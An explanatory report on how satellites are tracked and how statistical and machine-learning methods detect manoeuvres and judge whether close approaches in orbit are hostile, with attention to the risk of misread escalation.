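# Machine Learning in Space Situational Awareness and the Risk of Misread Escalation in Orbit

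## How satellites are watched and what can threaten them

Space situational awareness (SSA) means finding out what is in orbit, where it is and what it is doing. Armed forces, civil agencies and companies do this with radars, telescopes and satellite-based sensors, and they keep a catalogue of tracked objects with the latest estimate of each one's orbit. The US military calls its own version space domain awareness. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Space Situational Awareness* (2023), the Air Force introduced that term in 2019 because it wanted to know more about an object than its location.

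Much of this work is slow. When Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapon test in November 2021, US staff needed three months to catalogue the nearly 1,500 pieces. Armed forces and companies therefore use machine learning, software that learns patterns from past examples, to detect when a satellite moves, comes close to another or loses its signal, and to estimate whether the cause is hostile. The danger is misread escalation, in which a conflict begins or worsens because somebody mistakes a harmless or ambiguous event for an attack or preparation for one. When a satellite loses its signal, operators may not be able to tell at first whether a part failed or an adversary interfered.

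### Orbits, sensors and the catalogue

Most working satellites are in low Earth orbit (LEO), which reaches up to about 2,000 km. A satellite there circles the Earth in roughly 90 minutes and crosses the sky over any one place in about ten minutes. In geostationary orbit (GEO), about 36,000 km above the equator, a satellite takes a day to circle the Earth, so it stays over the same point on the ground. Navigation satellites mostly fly between LEO and GEO, and a few satellites follow long elliptical orbits that keep them over the far north for hours at a time.

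On 26 November 2026 there were 17,316 active satellites, according to *Satellite statistics* (2026) on astronomer Jonathan McDowell's website, Jonathan's Space Pages. SpaceX's Starlink internet constellation accounts for 11,177 of them. Another 3,844 can also manoeuvre (change orbit deliberately), so close to nine in ten active satellites can do so. McDowell counts 35,163 catalogued objects in all, including dead satellites, spent rocket stages and debris. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) gives about 15,800 working satellites and about 47,360 tracked objects for the same month. ESA's total is probably higher than McDowell's because of differences in what counts as catalogued. In October 2022 the US Space Force was tracking around 21,000 objects that it left out of its catalogue because the data on them fell short of its standards. ESA also estimates, from a statistical model, that 68,450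 objects larger than 10 cm are in orbit, so nobody regularly tracks some 20,000 of them.

Each kind of sensor has limits. A radar measures direction, and also distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. It works day and night, but echoes weaken steeply with range, and few radars reach GEO. A telescope on the ground reaches GEO easily, but it measures only direction and does not work in daylight or under cloud. GAO notes that neither can reliably separate two objects that are very close together, which is a problem when one satellite is slowly approaching another. Passive radio antennas can tell such a pair apart if both are transmitting. Satellites that carry sensors can observe their neighbours from nearby and above the weather.

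A single sighting does not determine an orbit very well. An orbit is described by six numbers: its size, its shape, the tilt of its plane against the equator, the direction the plane faces, the orientation of the ellipse within the plane, and the object's place along the ellipse at a given time. Software first has to decide which known object a new measurement belongs to. It then adjusts the six numbers until the predicted positions fit the measurements, usually from a day or two of sightings. The United States publishes the result as a two-line element set (TLE), a compact format that holds the six numbers and one more for air drag. Anyone can feed a TLE into a standard formula, SGP4, to predict the object's position. A TLE does not include its own uncertainty, so users have to measure that themselves.

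### Why an orbit estimate ages

Two 2026 papers tested the accuracy of TLEs by predicting a satellite's position from an old TLE and comparing it with a newer one. Jankovic (2026), in *How long can you trust a Starlink TLE?*, took 501 Starlink satellites over one month and found a median error of about 1 km after six hours and about 38 km after a week. Buitrago Montenegro (2026), in *Analysis of the Cosmos 2612*, measured two other satellites at a similar height. After a day, 95 per cent of predictions were within 1.04 km for one satellite and 0.76 km for the other; after a week, the figures were 32 and 21 km. The newer TLEs are also imperfect, and Jankovic estimates that the method cannot measure errors below about 1 km, so the six-hour figure mostly reflects the limits of the published data.

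The error builds up along the track because a satellite in a slightly larger orbit takes slightly longer to go round. If the estimated orbital radius a is wrong by Δa, the period is wrong by a fraction 3Δa/2a. Over one revolution, a path of length 2πa, the satellite ends up 3πΔa (about 9.4 times the error in radius) ahead of or behind its predicted position. A 10-metre error in the radius becomes 94 metres after one revolution. At fifteen revolutions a day, that grows to about 1.4 km in a day and 10 km in a week.

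Drag makes a satellite's position harder to predict. The thin upper air slows a satellite by an amount that depends on its shape and on solar activity, and forecasts of air density are poor. A steady error in the assumed drag produces a position error that grows with the square of time, while an error in the orbit's radius alone produces one that grows in proportion to time. Jankovic's curves for the newest Starlinks lie between those two cases.

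A more detailed physics model does not make up for inaccurate starting data. Jankovic also ran a far more detailed NASA model from the same TLEs, and after a week its median error was about 76 km, twice that of the simple formula. Better starting data does help. *Machine Learning Argument of Latitude Error Model for LEO Satellite Orbit* (2026) uses precise records with a typical position uncertainty of about 15 metres, and the median error was about 135 metres after a day to a day and a half. The two sets of starting data differ in quality roughly as public data differs from what a well-equipped tracker can hold, and even the good data loses most of its accuracy in little more than a day.

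All these figures assume that the satellite does not fire its engine. Once it does, the old estimate describes an orbit the satellite has left. At *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), a panel held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Clayton Swope of CSIS compared tracking by TLE to knowing when a plane left Dulles and in roughly which direction, then assuming it flies straight until the next radar picks it up. He and his fellow panellist Victoria Samson agreed that this was tolerable when satellites were few and mostly stayed put.

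In October 2026, the Russian military satellite Cosmos 2612 came very close to ICEYE-X36, a commercial radar-imaging satellite whose pictures Ukraine's forces have reportedly used. Estimates of the smallest distance in press reports ranged from about 26 to 500 metres. Buitrago Montenegro, using public TLEs, could only place it below 0.79 km. That is enough to establish that the approach was not due to natural drift, but not enough to tell a near-collision from a careful inspection.

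### Why most objects go unobserved most of the time

A ground sensor can see only what is above its horizon. If radars track a LEO satellite on four ten-minute passes in a day, which would be good coverage, they observe it for under three per cent of that day. Sensor time is also limited, so researchers treat catalogue upkeep as a scheduling problem. *VISTA* (2026) models a scheduler that assigns each sensor to one object or none at every step, while uncertainty grows about every object not being observed. Large modern radars can follow several objects at once, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

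The time between orbit updates (TLEs) is a rough measure of how closely satellites are tracked. The typical gap was 6.4 hours for ICEYE-X36 and 8.0 hours for Cosmos 2612, and one gap in a hundred lasted about a day or longer. Starlink satellites get a new TLE about every five hours, though Jankovic found one gap of 108 hours. Sensor locations also limit tracking. As of April 2022, every Space Force sensor able to track LEO objects was in the Northern Hemisphere, and GAO reported that the Space Force lost some objects for months at a time when the low point of their orbits shifted south. GAO's *National Security Space* (2026) reports that the government's network was still unevenly spread in August 2026.

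### Who does the watching

The US Space Surveillance Network supplies most public data. The Space Force's 18th Space Defense Squadron runs the daily work, and a separate task force watches for threats to US military satellites. GAO's 2023 list of unclassified ground sensors has 19 entries, six of which are radars used mainly to warn of missile attack. The Space Force has since added a radar that reaches GEO in any weather, part of a planned three-site network with Australia and Britain. US Space Command has had early use of the radar since September 2025, according to the U.S. Space Force's *New Deep Space Radar Capability Employed Early*. The United States also flies inspection satellites near GEO and launched the seventh and eighth in February 2026.

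Much less is public about how countries other than the United States track satellites. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026) credits China with ground sensors and at least ten satellites for watching other satellites. *Pulling Latin America into China's Orbit*, a report by the House Select Committee on China, argues that nominally civilian Chinese sites in Latin America feed the Chinese military's tracking. Both accounts come from an adversary of China. Russia keeps a catalogue somewhat smaller than the American one but stronger in GEO, if a secondary summary by New Space Economy is right. European states pool their radars and telescopes in a consortium, EU Space Surveillance and Tracking.

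Companies now matter nearly as much as states in tracking satellites. LeoLabs, Slingshot and COMSPOC sell tracking data and analysis. A marketplace through which the US military buys space data listed 319 vendors in July 2026. One firm told GAO it had access to more than 300 sensors on five continents.

Open sources cover some countries' satellites more fully than others'. The public catalogue omits some objects on national-security grounds, and Samson, who co-edits the Secure World Foundation's yearly survey of space weapons, said at the CSIS panel that American companies readily discuss Russian and Chinese manoeuvres but not American ones. A model trained only on these sources would get far more examples of suspicious behaviour by some countries than by others, whatever the true proportions.

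### What can threaten a satellite

A counterspace capability is any means of disrupting, damaging or destroying satellites, their signals or their ground stations. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*, published in April 2026, sorts these capabilities into five kinds and surveys 13 countries: the United States, Russia, China, India, Australia, France, Germany, Iran, Israel, Japan, North Korea, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

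*Direct-ascent* weapons are missiles that climb from Earth to strike a satellite. The United States, the Soviet Union and Russia, China and India have all tested destructive anti-satellite (ASAT) weapons, and their tests have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, 2,773 of which are still in orbit. *Co-orbital* weapons go into orbit first and then manoeuvre to the target. Peaceful tasks such as refuelling or inspecting a satellite require the same skills, because they also involve rendezvous and proximity operations (RPO), in which one spacecraft deliberately flies close to another or docks with it. In 2022 a Chinese satellite towed a dead navigation satellite out of GEO, which an observer could describe as clearing debris or as a demonstration that China can drag satellites away.

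*Electronic warfare* consists mainly of jamming, which drowns a radio signal in noise, and spoofing, which imitates the signal with a false one. *Directed energy* attacks use lasers or microwaves to dazzle a sensor or burn out its electronics. *Cyber* attacks target computers on the satellite or on the ground, and they can be directed at the wrong organization. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) describes a Russian hacktivist group that called for an attack on ICEYE, the company that owns ICEYE-X36, but published the web address of an ESA site.

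Only non-destructive counterspace weapons have been used in active conflicts. In January 2026, for example, Iran spoofed Starlink terminals and briefly cut its own population off from the internet during protests. A warning system that learns from past cases therefore has no wartime example of a destructive attack. The attacks that do occur are also the hardest to attribute. The Aerospace Corporation, a US research centre for military space, rates missile and collision attacks as easier to attribute than jamming or spoofing, and warns that lasers and microwaves may leave little trace.

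### The satellites that nuclear forces depend on

A false alarm about most satellites would cause a diplomatic row, but the stakes are higher when the satellite is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the warning sensors, links and procedures through which a state controls its nuclear forces. Nivedita Raju and Tytti Erästö describe how NC3 uses satellites in a 2023 background paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Early-warning satellites, mostly in GEO or in long elliptical orbits over the north, carry infrared sensors that detect the heat of a missile while its engine burns. They give the first sign of a nuclear attack, which ground radars then confirm. The United States and Russia both keep the option of launch on warning, firing back before the incoming missiles land, which depends on the extra minutes of warning these satellites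 provide. Other satellites carry orders to nuclear forces, help choose targets or detect nuclear explosions.

In 2023 the American early-warning system had six main satellites in GEO and more sensors on satellites in elliptical orbits. Russia's system had decayed badly by 2002, and Russia has since rebuilt part of it. In 2022 the US Defense Department counted at least three Chinese early-warning satellites, which China lists as communications satellites.

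Few of these satellites do only nuclear work. American early-warning satellites also cue defences against shorter-range missiles in regional wars. An enemy might blind one to get conventional missiles through, and Washington could read this as the start of a nuclear strike. Swope doubts that a clear line between nuclear and ordinary satellites still exists, and he thinks states have been testing it, since interference that was unthinkable during the Cold War now goes unpunished.

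### From sighting to response

Suppose a satellite in GEO starts to drift towards one of those early-warning satellites. A telescope records its position, perhaps hours after it began to move. Software compares the sighting with the predicted orbit and may flag the manoeuvre, miss it, or flag one that never happened. Analysts, increasingly with the help of a model's score, then judge whether the drift is routine or a hostile approach. If the early-warning satellite loses its signal in the meantime, they must also find out why. A commander has to decide how far to trust their judgement in the time remaining. The response might be to wait, move the threatened satellite, telephone the other government or interfere with the approaching satellite. The approaching satellite's owner will use its own sensors and software to interpret whatever the commander does.

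## How software detects that a satellite has moved

Sensors seldom observe a satellite firing its engine, so software infers the burn from measurements of the satellite's position. It projects the last orbit estimate forward to the time of a new observation, subtracts the predicted measurement from the real one, and checks whether the difference is larger than ordinary error would produce. Zhou, Armellin and colleagues (2025), in *Maneuver Detection via a Confidence Dominance Maneuver Indicator*, call this method simple but note that it depends heavily on the quality of the starting orbit estimate and on sensor noise.

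### Testing the residual

The difference between the measurement and the prediction is the residual. A residual of 2 km means little by itself, because orbit errors are much larger along a satellite's track than across it. Software therefore weighs each residual against the usual error in that direction and combines the results into one number, the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

Here ν is the column of residuals, νᵀ is the same column written as a row, and S is the covariance matrix, a table of the typical errors in each direction and how they vary together. S includes both prediction uncertainty and sensor noise. If errors in different directions are independent, the formula amounts to dividing each residual by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up.

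Suppose the standard deviation is 1 km along the track and 0.2 km across it, and a satellite is 2 km ahead of its predicted position and 0.6 km to one side. The along-track residual contributes (2/1)² = 4 and the sideways residual (0.6/0.2)² = 9, so d² is 13. The sideways residual contributes more, despite being shorter, because sideways errors are normally smaller. If the satellite has not manoeuvred, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each residual, and exceeds 13 only about 0.15 per cent of the time. An operator willing to accept false flags in 1 per cent of tests would set the threshold at 9.2, so the software would flag this satellite.

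That 1 per cent holds only if S is right. Users of TLEs have to estimate S from how far off predictions from earlier TLEs were. If S is too small, the software reports ordinary error as manoeuvres, and if S is too large, it misses real manoeuvres.

### How far a small burn carries a satellite

A burn along the direction of travel changes how long each orbit takes, so the satellite moves further from where it would have been with every revolution. An increase in speed of Δv (delta-v) raises the orbit's average radius a by Δa = 2aΔv/v, where v is the orbital speed. The period grows by a fraction 3Δa/(2a), which equals 3Δv/v. After a time t, the satellite is about 3 × Δv × t behind its original schedule. A burn of 0.1 m/s puts it about 26 km behind after a day, and a burn of 1 cm/s about 2.6 km.

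That shift is visible in public data only if it stands out from the error of an old TLE. For satellites in LEO, Jankovic measured the error below at six hours, and Buitrago Montenegro measured those at a day and a week.

| Time since burn | Shift from 0.1 m/s | Shift from 1 cm/s | Shift from 1 mm/s | Error of an old TLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 6.5 km | 0.65 km | 0.06 km | about 1 km (median) |
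| 1 day | 26 km | 2.6 km | 0.26 km | 0.8–1.0 km (95% of cases) |
| 1 week | 181 km | 18 km | 1.8 km | 21–32 km (95% of cases) |

A burn of 0.1 m/s stands out as soon as the next TLE arrives, typically within six to eight hours. A burn of 1 cm/s is still within the prediction error at six hours but stands out after a day. By the end of the week it is hidden again, because the error of the old prediction grows faster than the drift, so software has only a few days to find it. A burn of 1 mm/s never stands out in a single comparison of an old prediction with a new TLE.

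A burn's direction affects how easily it is detected as much as its size does. A sideways burn tilts the orbit without changing its period, so the satellite swings back and forth across its old path and does not drift away. In LEO, a sideways burn of 0.1 m/s moves the satellite by at most about 90 metres, which is too little to show in TLEs. The 3 × Δv × t rule holds only over whole revolutions, and in GEO one revolution takes a day. For about five hours after a forward burn of 1 m/s, a GEO satellite is ahead of where it would have been, by no more than 7 km, and then it falls behind. A day after the burn it is about 260 km behind.

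Burns too small to detect can still greatly change the risk of a collision. On 10 February 2009 the communications satellite Iridium 33 collided with Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian satellite. About ten hours earlier Iridium 33 had made two routine burns of 2 mm/s each, half a revolution apart. One such burn shifts a satellite by about 200 metres in ten hours. Oltrogge, Cornelius and colleagues, in *Addressing the Debilitating Effects of Maneuvers on SSA Accuracy and Timeliness*, reconstructed the approach with and without the burns. Including them reduced the predicted miss distance from 230 metres to 45 metres and raised the chance of a collision from effectively zero to about one in a thousand. Iridium had planned the burns, but the government's prediction left them out.

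### Burns that the orbit fit absorbs

Most catalogues use batch fits, which fit a single orbit to a set of sightings and assume that the satellite made no burns between them. If it did, the fitted orbit is a compromise that matches neither the old orbit nor the new one, and the residuals spread over the whole period instead of jumping at the moment of the burn. In one GEO example from Oltrogge and colleagues, a batch fit lagged two to five days behind the satellite's manoeuvres, with position errors of 100 to 1,000 km.

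Better physics models do not fix this problem. In a US Commerce Department trial in early 2023, the company COMSPOC compared several sources of orbit data for 100 satellites in GEO and medium orbits. For one satellite, TLEs were usually wrong by 1 to 4 km. After burns on 23 and 25 January, both the TLEs and the government's more precise catalogue became less accurate, to the same degree. Oltrogge and several co-authors work for COMSPOC, which sells an alternative to batch fitting, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison, but the weakness they describe follows from the method.

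COMSPOC's alternative is a sequential filter, usually a form of Kalman filter. It updates the orbit at every observation, placing the new estimate between the prediction and the measurement, closer to whichever is less uncertain. Once the filter has a precise orbit, it gives new observations little weight, and a burn shows up as a growing residual. Operators can instead raise the filter's process noise, its allowance for unknown forces, so that it follows the satellite through the burn. However, Oltrogge and colleagues warn that the stated uncertainty may then be off by several orders of magnitude, and a residual test that uses it has little power.

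The most reliable remedy is for operators to announce their burns. Oltrogge and colleagues find that at least 95 per cent of planned manoeuvres happen as predicted. But operators of military satellites rarely share their plans. Luch, a Russian signals-intelligence satellite, burns about twice a day while holding its position beside commercial satellites in GEO, so software rarely has a burn-free stretch of tracking data to fit an orbit to.

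### Running two models at once

Software can also directly compare how well a burn and no burn explain the observations. An interacting multiple-model filter does this by tracking the satellite with two models at once. Both include gravity, but the coast model allows only small random disturbances, while the manoeuvre model allows disturbances large enough to cover a burn. For each new observation, the filter calculates how probable it is under each model, then revises the probability of a manoeuvre using Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence.

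Suppose the filter starts from a 1 per cent chance that the satellite has begun to manoeuvre since the last observation, and the new sighting is 200 times as probable under the manoeuvre model as under the coast model. The probability of a manoeuvre becomes 200 × 0.01 / (200 × 0.01 + 0.99), or 67 per cent, and a filter with a cut-off at 50 per cent declares a manoeuvre. If the filter had started from 0.1 per cent, the same sighting would have raised the probability to 17 per cent, and the filter would not have declared a manoeuvre.

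Outsiders must choose that starting probability without knowing how often a foreign military satellite will manoeuvre. Some filters adjust it using their own output, but Han, Choi and Kong (2026) showed in *Reference-Filter-Driven Transition Probabilities for IMM-Based Satellite Maneuver Detection* that this can hide a small burn. Before each prediction, the filter blends the two models' estimates. After the burn, the blending pulls the coast model towards the satellite's new path, so its residual shrinks and the evidence of the burn disappears. Han and colleagues therefore take the evidence from a separate coast-only filter that is not blended. As that filter's squared Mahalanobis distance grows, the starting probability rises smoothly from 0.5 per cent towards 60 per cent.

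The new filter was tested in a simulation in which orbiting telescopes measured a GEO satellite's direction every minute. An ordinary two-model filter reported a manoeuvre in 6 per cent of the runs with a 1 m/s burn and in 11 per cent of the runs with no burn. The new filter detected 80 per cent of 1 m/s burns along the orbit, after a median of 107 minutes, and 98 per cent of those out of the orbital plane, after a median of 42 minutes. It detected 3 m/s burns in about nine minutes. It raised false alarms in 3.2 per cent of 500 burn-free runs, each of which lasted a little over six hours after the warm-up.

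The threshold sets how many burns the filter misses and how many it invents. Han and colleagues aimed for a false alarm in at most 5 per cent of runs. With 371 measurements in each run, the reference filter could cross its threshold by chance at no more than about one measurement in 7,400. They then tried a looser and a stricter setting:

| Chance of a false crossing per measurement | 1 m/s burns along the orbit detected | Burn-free runs with a false alarm (of 50) |
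|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 22% |
| 1 in 7,400 | 80% | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | 0% |

The looser setting also halved the median detection delay, to 52 minutes. At its original setting, the filter rarely detected burns of 0.3 m/s or less in the 280 minutes after each burn. Ground telescopes can find GEO burns of a few centimetres per second, but only when they next observe the satellite, hours or days later. The smallest detectable burn therefore depends on how long the operator can wait.

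### Gaps in tracking

Han and colleagues' filter found 80 per cent of the 1 m/s burns along the orbit when it had an observation every minute, a frequency possible only if several sensors concentrate on one satellite. With an observation every 15 minutes, it found 52 per cent. Catalogue tracking is far sparser, with hours between updates.

A gap in tracking also makes it harder to tell what the satellite did. A satellite in LEO that reappears 26 km behind its predicted position may have burned 0.1 m/s a day ago or 0.2 m/s half a day ago. A single sighting cannot distinguish these cases, but further sightings can, because the larger burn makes the satellite drift faster.

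### Forces that resemble thrust

A satellite can also leave its predicted path without firing a thruster. Solar storms heat the upper atmosphere, which expands and becomes denser in low Earth orbit. The extra drag acts like a weak, continuous burn against the direction of travel. Its effect accumulates, so the satellite shifts by 1.5 × acceleration × time². An unforecast extra drag of one ten-millionth of a metre per second squared moves a satellite by about 1.1 km in a day and 4.5 km in two, which is enough to trigger a test tuned to detect burns of a centimetre per second. A storm slows every satellite at similar heights, so analysts can look for the same shift in dead satellites nearby. This check is imperfect because drag differs between satellites, and a burn made during a storm is somewhat harder to detect.

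In GEO, drag is negligible, but errors in modeling the pressure of sunlight can look like a maneuver. The acceleration from sunlight depends on the satellite's area, mass and reflectivity, which outsiders know only roughly. Many GEO satellites now use electric engines, which push weakly for long periods instead of in short, strong burns. The residual then grows gradually, much as it would if the sunlight model were slightly wrong.

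### Learned detectors

Thresholds that suit one satellite or sensor often fail on another. Learned detectors instead use labelled examples to learn what counts as a maneuver. For his master's degree at Delft University of Technology, Achyuthan (2026) trained one to distinguish weak thrust in GEO from errors in modelling sunlight pressure (*A Physics-Informed Approach to Low-Thrust Maneuver Detection and Thrust Recovery*).

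For training data, Achyuthan simulated 8,400 trajectories of 16 to 48 hours. A third had no thrust, a third had a weak constant thrust, and in a third the satellite's area-to-mass ratio differed from the assumed one. Each trajectory had a position and velocity every ten minutes, with random errors of about 50 metres and 5 mm/s. The detector was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and retains information from earlier steps. This suits the task because a single position hardly differs between the three cases, so the detector has to use the trend. Achyuthan gave it quantities that show the trend more clearly than raw coordinates do, such as how elliptical the orbit has become.

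The network classified 95.3 per cent of the test trajectories correctly without measurement noise and 88.7 per cent with it. Most of its errors were confusions between a wrong sunlight model and a normal orbit. It flagged half of the thrusting satellites within 8.4 hours and 90 per cent within 16.5 hours. On the same noisy data, a conventional test for jumps in orbital energy classed almost everything as normal at a threshold of three standard deviations and almost everything as abnormal at 1.5. A Kalman filter, which Achyuthan tried on only about 30 trajectories, detected most of the thrust but classed nearly all the wrong-sunlight cases as normal because it absorbed the small steady error at each update.

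Once software detects thrust, analysts still need its strength and direction to judge where the satellite is going. Achyuthan estimated both with a physics-informed neural network, whose training penalises departures from both the data and the equations of motion. The method first computes the path the satellite would follow without thrust. The network then fits the deviation from that path, while the optimiser adjusts an estimate of the thrust, assumed constant, until the deviation obeys the equations. The median error was 0.9 per cent in strength and 0.6 degrees in direction, and the largest errors were 18 per cent and 13 degrees. The method was about ten times as accurate as a Kalman filter extended to estimate thrust when there was an observation every ten minutes, but the two were about equally accurate when there was one every two hours.

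The test used only simulated manoeuvres, and the conditions were mostly favourable. The thrust was constant and ran from the start of each trajectory, the errors were purely random, and the tracking was dense. But the thrust was weaker than real electric engines usually produce, which made the task harder.

### The MIT contest

A public contest run in 2024 by the ARCLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gives a better idea of how learned detectors cope with real orbits. Teams were asked to label the pattern of life of GEO satellites, meaning each satellite's usual sequence of station-keeping, drifting and other behaviour. Station-keeping is the small, routine burns that hold a GEO satellite in its place. *Satellite Pattern-of-Life Identification Challenge*, by Siew, Solera and colleagues, describes the dataset, SPLID, which contains 2,402 six-month trajectories in two-hour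 steps. Of these, 2,000 are simulated, 106 come from precise US military orbit messages and 296 come from TLEs.

A model had to mark each moment when a satellite started to drift, adjusted its drift or resumed station-keeping, separately for east–west and north–south motion. It also had to say whether the satellite was station-keeping afterwards and, if so, with chemical, electric or hybrid engines. A detection counted if it fell within a set time of the true event and carried the right label. The score, called F2, combined precision P, the share of a model's detections that were right, with recall R, the share of true events that it found:

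F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

The formula favours recall. A model with 90 per cent recall and 60 per cent precision scores 0.82, while one with the figures reversed scores 0.64. That makes sense if a missed event is worse than a false alarm. A warning system that could set off a confrontation may need to favour precision instead, so the contest's ranking might not apply to it. For the ten finalists, the organisers gave 80 per cent of the weight to the model's score and 20 per cent to a written report.

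Thirty-five teams submitted models. Hawaii2024 won with a network that combined an LSTM with convolutional layers, which scan a sequence for short recurring patterns. According to Siew, Solera and colleagues (2025), in *AI Challenge for Satellite Pattern-of-Life Identification*, the next two teams used gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors of those before it. The leaderboard on MIT ARCLab's *AI Challenge* page shows that the runner-up, Millennial-IUP, scored slightly higher on the model alone, but Hawaii2024 overtook it on the written report.

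*Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner's F2 score was 0.95 on the partial test set used for the public leaderboard during the contest and 0.81 on the full hidden set. The partial set contained no TLE data, but 296 of the 502 trajectories in the full set came from TLEs. The training data had not prepared the models for these, since 1,870 of its 1,900 trajectories were simulated and none came from TLEs. Siew and colleagues also report that the finalists detected 58 to 87 per cent of events on the partial set and 53 to 69 per cent on the full one. Those percentages are probably lowered by false detections as well as missed events, because a model must find at least 77 per cent of events to reach an F2 of 0.81.

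Even the lower scores overstate how well the models would work as warning systems. Each model could use all six months of data, including what the satellite did after each change, so the contest did not measure how quickly a live system would detect a change.

### Detection in service

In *Advancing Space Domain Awareness through Data Science*, Phillip Schmedeman, a US Army major at US Space Command, compared reports from five commercial detection providers with a record, obtained from Intelsat and NASA, of about 9,000 manoeuvres that 67 satellites made over six months. All but one of the satellites were in GEO. The best detection rates, 93 to 100 per cent, came from providers that covered only a few of the satellites. The provider with the broadest coverage detected 18.5 per cent. Median detection times ranged from 2.7 to 21.7 hours, against an operational requirement of under two hours.

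The false-positive rates ranged from 31.6 to 95.3 per cent. A false positive here is a reported manoeuvre that matches no verified one, so the rate appears to be the share of a provider's reports that were wrong. The threshold in a residual test controls a different measure, the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless events that a detector flags.

Schmedeman has also looked for signs that could shorten the delay, such as a change in a satellite's brightness before it fires its thrusters. Brightness alone was not enough, because it also changes when a satellite turns its solar panels, moves an antenna, glints in the sun or enters the Earth's shadow. Schmedeman now plans to combine brightness with radio signals and manoeuvre history. In the verified record, the average satellite manoeuvred about three times every four days, so even a perfect detector would mostly detect routine upkeep.

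## How software judges whether a close approach is hostile

Most detected burns are routine, so somebody has to decide which ones matter. An anomaly detector scores how far a satellite's behaviour departs from what is usual for it or for similar satellites. An intent classifier assigns the behaviour a purpose, such as inspection or attack. Open research includes many anomaly detectors but few real tests of intent classifiers, because almost nobody outside the operating state knows the purpose of a military manoeuvre.

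The US Space Force ran into this difference when it changed what it asked of its engineers. Breaking Defense's *To kill the kill chains* reports that Col. Raj Agrawal, the new head of the unit responsible for space domain awareness, wanted tools that detect the start of a kill chain, the series of steps that ends in an attack. Maj. Sean Allen, who led the service's software laboratory for this work, said engineers took to the request because they could turn it into event detection, which they know how to measure. But they were still measuring events, most of which are not the start of an attack.

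### What is normal for one satellite

According to Shabarekh (2019), in *Efficient Object Maneuver Characterization for Space Situational Awareness*, a satellite's pattern of life depends on its physical properties, its orbit, the time of year and the objects around it. Patterns therefore differ a great deal, as Prothmann and colleagues show with two communications satellites in GEO. Horizons 3E, which has electric engines, fires them twice a day, while Galaxy 17, which has chemical engines, fires them every week or two. Two burns in a day would be strange only for Galaxy 17.

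None of the behaviour labels in the MIT contest refers to hostility. A GEO satellite that starts to drift has broken its pattern, but it may be moving to a new position, retiring, or approaching another satellite. A satellite can also behave oddly without threatening another country. LeoLabs watched Resurs-P3, a Russian Earth-observation satellite, make a large manoeuvre in November 2022 after years of inactivity and then approach Cosmos-2562, a Russian military satellite.

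### Russian satellites before the invasion of Ukraine

Kurtenbach, Manly and Metzinger (2025), of Kansas State University, tried to use anomaly scores to warn of war. In *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity*, they collected the TLEs of 2,544 Russian objects, excluding debris, and trained a separate autoencoder for each. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a measurement into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on a satellite's normal record, it reconstructs normal measurements well and unusual ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as an anomaly score.

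The training data covered four years and ended on 23 August 2021. Kurtenbach and colleagues then counted the observations in which the models' error for any of the six orbital numbers passed a threshold. The models flagged 0.19 per cent of observations between February and August 2021, 3.01 per cent in the six months before the invasion of 24 February 2022, about sixteen times the earlier rate, and 27.83 per cent in the two years after it. Kurtenbach and colleagues conclude that changes in orbital behaviour can help warn of future conflicts.

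The comparison does not support that conclusion. The models trained on four years of data that include the quiet half-year but not the half-year before the invasion. A model usually rebuilds its training data better than new data, so the error would probably have risen when the training period ended even if no satellite had done anything unusual. The monthly counts fit this explanation, rising from 671 anomalies in August 2021 to 4,297 in September, the first full month after the training data stop. The rate then climbed for two more years, as it would if the orbits kept drifting out of the range covered by the training data. Solar activity was also rising in those years, which would have added drag. Most of the 2,544 objects must also have been dead, since Russia operated far fewer satellites than that, so their anomalies could not have been preparation for an invasion.

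These figures may contain a real signal, but the study cannot isolate it. Kurtenbach and colleagues could not check the flags against known manoeuvres. They measured accuracy by agreement with a simple statistical rule for outliers, and on that measure their network scored 0.764 and a much older method 0.758. A better test would train the same models on data ending in, say, 2018, and count the anomalies in a half-year that no war followed. Kurtenbach and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis on other conflicts and on military exercises.

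Hindsight makes the problem worse, because the researchers knew the date of the invasion when they chose their periods, and almost any six months contain some odd behaviour that would look like preparation if a war followed. The small group of "technology applications" satellites showed anomalies from September 2021 and a sharp change just before the invasion. Most of the anomalies came from SamSat-218D, a tiny educational satellite that a university in Samara built to test attitude control. Kurtenbach and colleagues present it as an example of how their method finds objects worth a closer look. But if the satellite's purpose had been secret, the same anomalies would have looked like part of the build-up.

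### Scoring satellites in pairs

Detectors that examine one satellite at a time are also weak because the target of a stalking approach often does nothing. The telling feature is how the two satellites move relative to each other, so *PairWatch* (Kwon and Yoon, 2026) uses a detector that scores pairs. It computes both orbits from public TLEs for every hour of a fourteen-day window. The detector's inputs for each hour are how fast the distance between the satellites is shrinking or growing, their relative speed, and the angle between their orbital planes.

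The detector omits distance by design. An inspector satellite can wait hundreds of kilometres away before it closes in, and some harmless satellites fly closer to each other than most stalking satellites fly to their targets. A detector that relied on distance would miss the waiting phase or flag every close formation.

PairWatch adapts the Anomaly Transformer, a neural network for finding odd stretches in a series of measurements. The network tries to rebuild each hour of the window from the other hours, using "attention" weights that set how much each of those hours counts. It learns one set of weights from the data and computes a second set from a rule. In the original network, the rule gives the most weight to hours close together in time. Kwon and Yoon changed it so that hours days apart also count as close if the satellites' relative motion was similar.

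A deliberate approach followed by a deliberate retreat should then stand out, because the retreat resembles the approach in reverse. The rule compares speeds both with and without their sign, because with signs alone, closing at 5 km/s and separating at 5 km/s would count as opposites. The score for a window is the total rebuilding error, with errors counted more heavily in the hours when the learned weights stay closest to the rule.

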